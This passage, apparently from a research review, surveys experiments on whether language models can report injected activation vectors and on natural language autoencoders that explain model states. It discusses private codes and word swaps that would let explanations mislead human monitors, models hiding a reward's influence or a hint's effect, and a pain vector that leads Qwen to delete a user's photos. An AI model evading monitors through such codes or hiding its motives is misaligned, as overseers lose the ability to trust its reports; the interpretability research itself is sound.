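- The descriptions spoke of thoughts injected into the model's activations (which was true), of changes to its weights (which was false), of a concept made "more salient" by unstated means, or, in poetic language, of something "echoing".
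- The background was either nothing or one of five texts: an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, meaningless filler, a poetic text, a text about gardening, and a history of introspection in psychology.

They injected the vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation and removed it before asking the question. The model could then detect the injection only through its effect on the stored results for the earlier tokens.

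With the true description and no background text, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% in sham runs and 0.3% after an injection. With the text about how models might introspect, these probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. The reported accuracy is the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of not saying "yes" in a sham run. With the introspection text, it is (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%, where chance is 50%.

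| Accuracy with the true description | No background text | Text about how models might introspect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |

With the text that helped both Qwen models, Llama did worse than chance, saying "yes" less often after an injection than in sham runs. On the 32B model, the vague description worked best, and combining it with meaningless filler gave the highest accuracy, 84%. The false description did about as well as the true one, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention it had undergone. A single prompt is therefore not enough to judge whether a model can detect injections.

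To check whether injection pushes the model towards "yes" regardless of the question, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked 16 questions whose answer is always "no" and eight whose answer is always "yes". Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on both sets. This control is weaker than it seems, because even a large push barely changes a probability that starts very close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80, but the same push would raise a probability of 0.001% only to 0.08%. Their ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. The same push would raise a probability of 50% to 99%, but the observed shifts were at most 8 points.

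The results are harder to explain for a fourth group of questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, which have clear answers that the model often gets wrong. Injection moved the answers to these questions by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it moved them more than the answer to the question about injected thoughts. Injection may therefore have a larger effect on any answer the model is unsure about, including answers about its own state.

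Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found more information about content than Lederman and Mahowald had. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled for each run, and used the logit lens to see which number it favoured. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Under the best prompt, the states near the top of the model carried 1.66 bits about which concept had been injected. The favoured number was correct in 99.9% of cases when the concept was "programming", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Because the answer was a number, a tendency to write the injected word can't explain these results.

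Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation. The model's internal states contained the most information about the injected concept under a prompt for which the model detected injections no better than chance.

### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

A model that reports an injection may have detected only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third condition, which they call "gaslight". They injected nothing and began the prompt with about 20 lines telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every reply.

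When models could only report an injection or no injection, several often reported an injection on the gaslight trials. The table gives the share of trials on which each model reported an injection. Llama 3.1 70B also had the option of reporting a manipulated prompt.

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, two options | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
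| Llama 3.1 8B, two options | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three options | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

Gemma's results in the first two columns match Lindsey's pattern, with no false claims and some detections. But Gemma was more than four times as likely to report an injection after a strange prompt as after a real injection.

Under this wording, Llama 3.1 70B distinguished the conditions to some extent, since it reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when there wasn't. However, it attributed real injections to the prompt (37.6%) almost as often as it reported them correctly. Under another wording, it performed near chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity and don't show that the models specifically detect changes to their hidden states.

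Llama's errors on the gaslight trials complicate this conclusion. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, but the model identified it in only 27.7% of these trials and reported that nothing had happened in 55.0%, so it had trouble with the task even when it needed no introspection. The injections also differed from Lindsey's. Most of the models did best with injections at layers 2 to 8, where an added vector may resemble a change of input, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude.

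Lindsey has some evidence that Claude models can distinguish thoughts from text. In a separate experiment, he gave the models a sentence to read while injecting a vector for an unrelated word at the same tokens. All the models could both copy the sentence and name the word they were "thinking" about, well above chance. If the injection had merely made them misread the sentence, they would have copied it incorrectly. However, the ability to report both doesn't show that a model knows where each came from.

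Models that process images can mistake an injected concept for something in the picture. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asked such models about injected concepts while they processed a picture. When the picture suppressed reports of an injected thought, the models frequently said that they could see the concept in the image. Replacing the states over the image with those from a plain grey image restored the reports, but only if the replacement began by layer 15. Adding a vector that favours reporting an injection also restored correct reports under one prompt. Under a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the models claimed to detect injections more often but did not name the concept correctly more often, as a bias towards answering "yes" would predict.

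### Injected pain

The experiments so far mostly used ordinary nouns. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (November 2026) asked whether models can report a state that matters more. Earlier that year, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding it to a running model made the model more likely to choose harmful actions. Ferrara tested whether the model could also say that something had changed.

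The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. It also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of added weights, that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to remove the models' habit of denying feelings. The procedure builds on Ferrara's earlier framework, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026):

1. Give the model a neutral task and add a vector to its states while it reads the task and writes its answer. The vector stands for pain, sadness or fear, or is one of three random directions.
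2. In a new turn, ask what changed. The model chooses among pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional character, and nothing.
3. Put the question in one of three ways: as a research check, as a question about injected patterns, or as "how do you feel right now?".
4. Repeat with 120 tasks and four doses. The dose is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the model's states at that layer, and ranges from 0.3 to 1.5.

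Each report has a matching text-only report. In the text-only case, the model sees the same conversation, including the answer it wrote under the injection, but no vector acts on any token. If the model can infer sadness from a gloomy answer, it can do so in both cases, so only the difference between the reports can come from the altered states.

Ferrara matched the random vectors to the pain vector by effect rather than length, so that a model that detected only disruption would not seem to recognise pain. He measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. He then rescaled the random vectors until their average divergence was within 3% of the pain vector's.

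Each version of a model gives 49 reports per task and wording. Six vectors at four doses, each reported with and without the altered states, account for 48, and a sham run adds one. With 120 tasks and three wordings, that makes 17,640 reports per version, or 52,920 in total for the two smaller models and the 7B model with its adapter.

These reports contain 108 combinations of model version, wording, dose and emotion, each with 120 pairs. In 106 of them, no pair had the model naming the right emotion with the altered states but not from the text alone. A result of 0 in 120 puts the true rate below 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The other two combinations each had one such pair, which puts the rate below 3.9%. With altered states at the highest dose, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials under one wording, but it also named pain in 3 of the 120 text-only trials.

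In one combination, Llama signalled some change 6.7 percentage points more often with the altered states than from the text, without naming pain. With so many comparisons, this one difference may be due to chance. Qwen 32B never named pain in the 2,880 trials with an injected vector across both versions of the model.

With the adapter, Qwen 7B answered the question about injected patterns by reporting "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials. It gave that answer just as readily in sham runs, where nothing was injected, so the adapter had replaced one fixed answer with another. Without the sham runs, an experimenter could have mistaken the answer for detection.

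### Asking while the vector is still active

In these runs, no vector acted on the tokens of the question or the report. The models might do better if asked while still in the altered state, so Ferrara also tried keeping the vector on until the report was finished. At a dose of 0.6, close to the original pain study's, pain appeared in 1.9% of reports from Qwen 7B with its adapter and in none from the other four versions.

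At 1.5, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote long passages of self-reproach. A second model sorted these into the five categories, and two further conditions helped to interpret them. In the outside passage condition, the same steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral text supposedly written by someone else. In the outside reader condition, a model with no injection judged the steered model's answer to the task. The table shows how often the responses in each condition mentioned pain when the injected vector was pain.

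| Model | About itself | About an outside passage | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with adapter | 2.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with adapter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Llama's 37.8% is not a strong result, because the middle column shows that it found pain just as often in a neutral text about something else. The vector was affecting every judgement about emotion. The comparison is imprecise at this dose and can't rule out an advantage of up to about ten points for the self-report. The last column shows that another model could often recognise pain in the steered model's answers. The text-only reports were weak because the models rarely used this evidence when asked about themselves, naming pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials at this dose.

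Results were better for sadness and fear. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the models named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when describing the outside passage. For fear in Qwen 7B at the high dose, the rates were 37.2% for itself and 7.5% for the passage. In two comparisons, both for sadness, the models named the emotion more often when describing the passage.

### Checking that a report was possible

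A negative result means little if the information never reached the place where the model forms its answer. Ferrara used two positive controls to check this. The first was a linear probe on the state at the last token before the report. It distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in the smaller models, compared with 58% to 77% when the model had only the altered text. So the states contained the answer, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

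For the other control, he trained a new adapter to report the injected condition. The text was identical in every condition, so the adapter could learn only from the states. After training on 80 tasks, it reported the condition correctly on all 40 new tasks in the 7B and 8B models. Without the adapter, the same models never named an emotion. The procedure can therefore produce correct reports from the states.

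Training probably created this ability rather than uncovering an existing one. Ferrara trained adapters on six vectors and tested them on five others. Under the wording used in training, the adapters named the new vectors correctly in 0% to 6% of trials. Qwen's adapter called sadness "pain" every time, and pain was the closest vector it had learned. A general ability to report internal states should have identified the new vectors more often.

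The vector also changed what the models did. Ferrara asked Qwen 32B to choose between a button that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. It chose deletion in none of the sham trials, 29% of trials with the sadness vector and 80% of trials with the pain vector. A similar choice between deleting files and doing nothing depended heavily on which button the prompt described first, so such rates are not a reliable measure of the state's strength. Still, the vector had large effects on behaviour that the model's reports did not reveal.

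We can be less sure that "pain" is the right word for the state. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" under the pain vector, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of its 160 completions under any vector contained a word for physical pain. Outside readers also often judged the steered Qwen models' answers to be sad. A model that declined to call this state pain might therefore have been right, but that doesn't explain why the models so often reported that nothing had changed.

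Qwen 32B without its adapter answered "nothing" in all 17,640 reports, and such fixed answers could also have hidden a weak signal. Ferrara therefore measured the probabilities of eleven possible answers in the smaller models. In Qwen, injecting a vector for joy, calm, the ocean or music sometimes raised the probability of the matching answer more than that of any other, and by more than the text explained. The pain and sadness vectors never did this, nor did any vector in Llama.

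### How much access the reports show

Concept injection has an advantage over self-report tests in which a classifier could predict the labels from the sentences alone. The prompt doesn't reveal whether the experimenter injected a vector, so a correct report has to depend on the model's internal states. Researchers disagree about how it depends on them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a general push toward "yes" explains the "yes" answers. In the two largest open models, it doesn't explain all of them at some layers, but correct names for the injected concept are much rarer and come partly from the vector's effect on the answer. The published controls for Claude Opus 4.1 are good, but no one has reported a gaslight condition for it or the scores for "yes" and "no" behind its answers.

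Ferrara's negative result doesn't contradict Lindsey's positive one, because Ferrara tested much smaller models, used vectors that mostly represented emotions, and in the main runs stopped the injection before asking the question. Ferrara notes that larger models remain to be tested.

A model's denial is also weak evidence that it lacks access to its internal state. In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the logit lens showed a strong "yes" in layers 58 to 62 that faded in the last two or three layers, before the model answered "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how a default "no" can work in Gemma 3 27B. Certain features in late layers act as gates that favour the answer "no". An injected vector activates other features soon after the injection layer, and these suppress the gates. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite the same study's finding that removing the directions behind the model's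 refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. False claims rose much less, from 0% to 7.3%. Training may have taught models to deny internal states that they can partly detect.

For the post *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most capable closed models might be different, but Shiller argues that researchers with access to them now have to show that they are.

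### Detecting a state and representing it as one's own

Even if a report passed every control, there would still be philosophical disagreement about whether it counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection needs a second-order representation, meaning a representation about another of the model's states. They compare this to programs that use the values in their memory and can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Using a state can't be enough, because every layer of a language model takes hidden states as input. A model uses its states even when it classifies the sentiment of a film review, which nobody calls introspection.

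Their main example is a simple rule. Suppose that injecting a vector makes a hidden state longer, and that a detector for long states raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The model would reliably report injections, but the detector would respond only to length, and nothing in the model would need to represent the state as its own. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this rule from real self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues add that passing their three-way test would not establish self-monitoring either, since a model might learn to recognise the typical signature of an injection in the same way.

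Lindsey's fourth condition, that the model register its state before putting it into words, is close to this demand. If experimenters stimulate a model until it says "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" just because that word comes out next. Answering whether it notices an unexpected thought requires a further step, because "yes" is not itself the injected concept. Lindsey treats success on this question as indirect evidence of an internal representation about the thought. The evidence is only indirect because the length detector could also produce the "yes".

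*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends a less demanding standard. It counts detecting an internally caused change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the dependence is internal, and the report is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. By this standard, sensing an anomaly is a form of introspection rather than a rival explanation. The study identifies a small circuit of attention heads behind such reports and finds it in three model families. Lederman and Mahowald also treat detecting a change without identifying its content as introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's influential theory that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour afterwards.

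The two sides could agree on many of the facts about a circuit and still disagree about what to call it, but Singh and colleagues propose tests that also examine what the circuit responds to and how the model uses it. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence. It should also respond to injections that don't lengthen the state, but not to long states that occur naturally.

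One of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to the second test. The experimenters put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, and when asked, the model called it an accident. When they also injected a "bread" vector into the model's states before that point, it said it had intended the word. The model therefore drew on its earlier states to judge whether it had meant to say the word. A sceptic could answer that the vector made "bread" fit the context better.

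An investigator who only wants a dependable readout doesn't need to decide whether the model introspects, since a length detector would also find injections that lengthen the state. But such a detector would miss any change that didn't affect the length, and the model would keep reporting that nothing had happened.

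## Checking the claims inside a free-text explanation

The explanations written by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are harder to check than the self-reports in an injection experiment, which are usually a "yes" and one word. Each explanation contains several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. Lek and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5 7B. In the source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a sentence about someone's real name, but it gave three names, all wrong.

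### Training an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start, which covers the first three steps below, and then train the two models together:

1. They cut passages of text off at random points, run the target model on each passage and save the state over its last token.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next.
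3. They fine-tune one copy of the target model, the verbalizer, to write this list when given the state. They fine-tune another copy, the reconstructor, to output the state when given the list.
4. The verbalizer then writes several explanations of each new state, and the reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the explanations whose vectors came closest to the state. It also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vectors closer.

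Both models are trained to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Let h be a state scaled to length 1, z an explanation the verbalizer writes for h, and ĥ(z) the vector the reconstructor makes from z. If ĥ(z) also has length 1, the squared distance between the two vectors equals 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ(z)), so the loss depends only on the angle between them.

Claude has no access to the state in step 2, so the verbalizer starts by imitating guesses based on the text. The loss also has no term for truth or readability. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even though the fraction of variance explained (FVE) increased. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the explanations in English.

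A good reconstruction therefore shows that the explanation as a whole helps to identify the state, but it is weak evidence that any one sentence is true. A false sentence may make no difference to the reconstructed vector, or may even improve it if the false detail fits the subject, like the Korean chronicle mentioned earlier.

### Deleting or flipping one claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each one against the input text. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. These differences held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check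 on single claims.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor may be responding to how close a claim is to the text's topic, not to whether it is true. True claims are on average closest to the topic, related false claims are further away, and unrelated ones are furthest, so closeness alone would produce the same order.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a more precise test. Instead of deleting a claim, it replaces the claim with a false alternative, for example by changing "Tuesday" to "Friday", and leaves the rest of the explanation alone:

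grounding = reconstruction score of the explanation − its score with one claim flipped

The reconstruction score is 1 if the rebuilt vector matches the right state perfectly, and 0 if it resembles the right state no more than it resembles other states. On ordinary web text, explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.84. But flipping a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims in those explanations. The share was 4.2% with a cut-off of 0.02 and 1.6% with a cut-off of 0.10.

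Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the states were known to contain a topic, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses claims at the same rate, the real share would still be only about 7.5% (2.1/0.28).

Failing the flip test shows only that the reconstruction didn't depend on a claim, not that the claim is false. The score changed little under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the states about a third as accurately as they recovered the subject, so the states may contain few of the details that the explanations give. They probably contain some, though, because the target model's output layer could use such details to predict the next token.

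### Hidden codes and swapped words

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code that a human reader would misunderstand. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the explanations' paragraphs, paraphrased the text and translated it into French, keeping the meaning the same. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions, or shortening an explanation to two or three sentences, lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove information.

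The tests would detect a code that depends on exact wording or order. They would probably miss one in which ordinary words have exchanged meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that the reconstruction score can't detect such an exchange either. The argument needs only two words:

1. Take an NLA whose explanations correctly use "trademark" and "copyright".
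2. Change the verbalizer so that it writes "copyright" wherever it would have written "trademark", and the reverse.
3. Change the reconstructor so that it swaps the two words back before it reads the text.

If s is the swap, the new reconstructor outputs ĥ(s(s(z))), which equals ĥ(z) because swapping twice restores the original text. The reconstruction is the same for every state, so the loss and FVE don't change. But someone who reads the new explanations will believe that a user who asked about trademarks was asking about copyright. The same proof works for any reversible exchange of texts, so no FVE, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Translating the altered explanation into French wouldn't reveal the swap, because the French would also be about copyright.

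The proof shows that such an NLA could exist, not that training produces one. Training that starts from ordinary English and penalizes departures from it is unlikely to make an NLA swap two words. Denamganaï also notes that reconstruction and accuracy could still be correlated among NLAs trained in practice.

Dingeto found private codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the explanations that carried a code. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. Flipping a claim and checking whether it is true can therefore detect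 a code that paraphrasing would miss, but only where the investigator knows the truth.

### How often the claims are false

For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that training for reconstruction doesn't directly encourage confabulation. However, they would have expected the rate to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more.

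The claims seem less accurate for open models than for Claude. Lek and colleagues had a language model check the claims of four released NLAs against the source text. It found that the text contradicted or didn't support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5 7B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The disagreement with the Claude result may come partly from the models or from how each team counted claims, but better reconstruction didn't make the claims more accurate in either case.

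These rates cover only claims about the input text, so they don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about the model. Suppose an explanation says that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, but the user's message doesn't mention Russian. A judge would count the claim as unsupported even if it were correct. Investigators have no comparable rate for claims about the model, and they can't assume that those claims are more reliable than claims about the text.

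### An NLA that started from false claims

The verbalizer first learns by imitating Claude's guesses, so its later explanations may depend on how good those guesses were. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by changing only the instructions to Claude. For one NLA, Claude was told to write false statements related to the passage. For example, when the passage was about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in their explanations of 1,000 new texts.

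| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that started from false statements reconstructed nearly as well as the normal NLA, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Training the normal NLA raised its FVE but made its claims less plausible.

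This may be partly because the false explanations still contained some true statements. Claude almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly, even when told to invent everything, and the last token matters a lot for rebuilding the state at that token. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA only on the paragraph about the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the topic in ways that the reconstructor could learn.

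Training did remove material that didn't help with reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended each of Claude's explanations with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence every time during the warm start, then dropped it completely within 100 steps of joint training. A fixed sentence takes up space and doesn't help distinguish one state from another. False details that vary with the text can help, so the same training pressure doesn't remove them.

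The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more plausible claims with a lower FVE (0.61), so the low percentages may not apply to it. But the comparison is further evidence that FVE is a weak indicator of accuracy.

### Claims that nobody asked for

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and outside evidence. They also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. Hints in the question can influence an activation oracle's answer, whereas an NLA receives no question. An investigator also might not have thought to ask whether the model identified the user as a Russian speaker.

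When researchers trained verbalizers to answer questions, they saw that hints in the questions affected the answers. Asked about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than those from an NLA, because an oracle can build its answer around whatever the question mentions.

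This argument rules out the question as the source of the answer, but the answer could still come from the input text or the verbalizer's own tendencies. NLA explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, and the verbalizer starts training with ideas from Claude about what a language model might be thinking. Someone who searches hundreds of explanations for a striking remark may also find one by chance, so the investigator should count how often the same claim appears in explanations of unrelated inputs.

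### Telling a true account from a close false one

Someone who reads an explanation usually wants to know whether a particular statement about the model is true. Denamganaï tested this use directly with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B:

1. Take about 100 real conversations with a chatbot, read one state near the end of each, and have the NLA explain it.
2. Have a language model write short true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, its style, and what the user and the assistant did.
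3. Make up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright".
4. Give another language model the explanation and the full set of accounts, and ask which account the explanation supports.

In an easier version of the test, each false account was a true account of a different conversation. A judge reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.857, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, so it could usually identify the right conversation from the explanations. With the closely matched false accounts, its score fell to 0.615. The table gives the normalised gain, which subtracts the score the judge could achieve with evidence from another conversation.

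| What the judge read | Gain | Gain with the true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 12.5% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 25% |
| Transcript of Qwen's conversations | 99.7% | 92% |

The transcript's result was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a judge with the transcript had rejected. Still, a much smaller model that checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, so the differences weren't subtle.

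The NLA may not be responsible for all of the loss, because it received only one state from the end of a conversation, and that state may not contain every earlier detail. A general-purpose linear probe on the same states gained only 17%, and 5% after paraphrasing. The test shows that a single explanation is a poor substitute for the transcript, but it doesn't show how much a better method could have extracted from the state.

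Other methods of reading activations did no better. With Gemma, an activation oracle prompted with "Describe this text." gave the judge a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The oracle was tested with one generic request at a layer it wasn't trained on, so its result doesn't show what an oracle can do with a specific question.

Denamganaï also used the reconstructor as a judge. It turned the explanation and each account into vectors, then picked the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. For Qwen, the gain was 18% with the original wording but only 2% when a paraphrase replaced the true account. The reconstructor's choices apparently depended on how the true account was worded rather than on what it claimed.

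To check for private codes, Denamganaï had each NLA's reconstructor read the other NLA's explanations. For Qwen's explanations, the outside reconstructor did about as well as the original. For Gemma's, the original gained 12 points more with the unparaphrased explanations, which suggests that this pair shares some conventions. Both NLAs did poorly, so private codes can't be the main reason.

Explanations can nevertheless make information easier for a weak reader to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to judge when a prose passage was written, how old a blogger was and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate with NLA explanations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the information was available there and wasn't privileged. Qwen had apparently picked up cues in the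 text that it couldn't use when asked directly.

### A cause that the explanations never mentioned

Readers can tell from the transcript, without an NLA, whether a user asked about trademarks. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning.

Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint. If it answers D when given a hint that a professor supposedly favours D, the hint caused the answer. If the hint favours B and Qwen answers B, it would have given that answer anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the matching letter, so telling them apart requires the run without a hint. A judge had to decide whether the hint caused the answer from the NLA's explanation of Qwen's state just before it answered.

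None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. No method of judging from the explanations gained more than 8%.

A linear probe on the same states could distinguish the two cases. Its AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. These scores could partly reflect whether the hint was correct, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. Knowing only the correct answers would be enough to score 0.82 on one of the sets. On questions from that set where both hints pointed to wrong options, Qwen's probe still scored 0.84. The sample was small, but the 95% interval, 0.67 to 0.96, is entirely above 0.5.

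In Bazzani and Mossing's similar test with misleading black squares, scores rose early in training and then levelled off, possibly because the state contained little information about what the model would otherwise have done. In Denamganaï's test, the state contained the information but the explanations omitted it. The tests used different models and tokens, so both accounts could be right. Denamganaï also read explanations only at the token where the probe worked best, so an NLA might have mentioned the hint at another position.

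### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would leave claims about the model's reasoning untested. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. In that case, the score would hardly change whether the second claim was true, false or missing.

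In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the calculation, replacing it should not have changed the answer. A reconstruction score doesn't test a prediction like this. The phrases "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so both might help to reconstruct the vector, but only the first gives any information about how the model reached "Austin".

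Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user request for an odd one. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's explanation, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's state. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit mentioned the reward but didn't ask for odd numbers, so the vector can't have worked just by promoting the words in the edit. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't appear through Anthropic's public interface.

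Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but not that it was a belief about rewards. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. An intervention can thus support an explanation's claim that the state affects the answer without settling what to call the state.

### Proposed repairs

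Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. In the standard method, the reconstructor produces one vector, and they show that this can leave useful information unrewarded. Suppose a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left cancel out when averaged, so the best single guess has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation.

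The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify the state as "right", so the verbalizer earns a reward for including that word. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

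| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations were about as useful as before for answering questions about the text and predicting the model's behaviour. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can also favour unsupported wording.

For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the explanations and reward claims that were true of the text. Accuracy improved substantially, but the explanations became somewhat less sensitive to injected concepts. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. A judge that sees only the text also can't confirm claims about the model's hidden reasoning. Lek and colleagues avoided this kind of reward because it could steer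 explanations away from information that only the model's internal states contain.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The training score rose, but the independent flip test showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had mostly restructured its sentences. Dingeto therefore proposes RECAP, which changes the target model instead. It adds linear classifiers during the target's training and rewards the target for keeping chosen facts readable in its states. In the artificial stories and marketplace scenes, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

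On Pythia 160M, a small language model, the NLA stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it. A separate probe was more useful. Even when an adversary edited false explanations to improve their reconstruction scores, the probe distinguished true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on the ordinary model. But RECAP protects only facts that someone chose in advance, so it can't help with a motive that nobody suspected.

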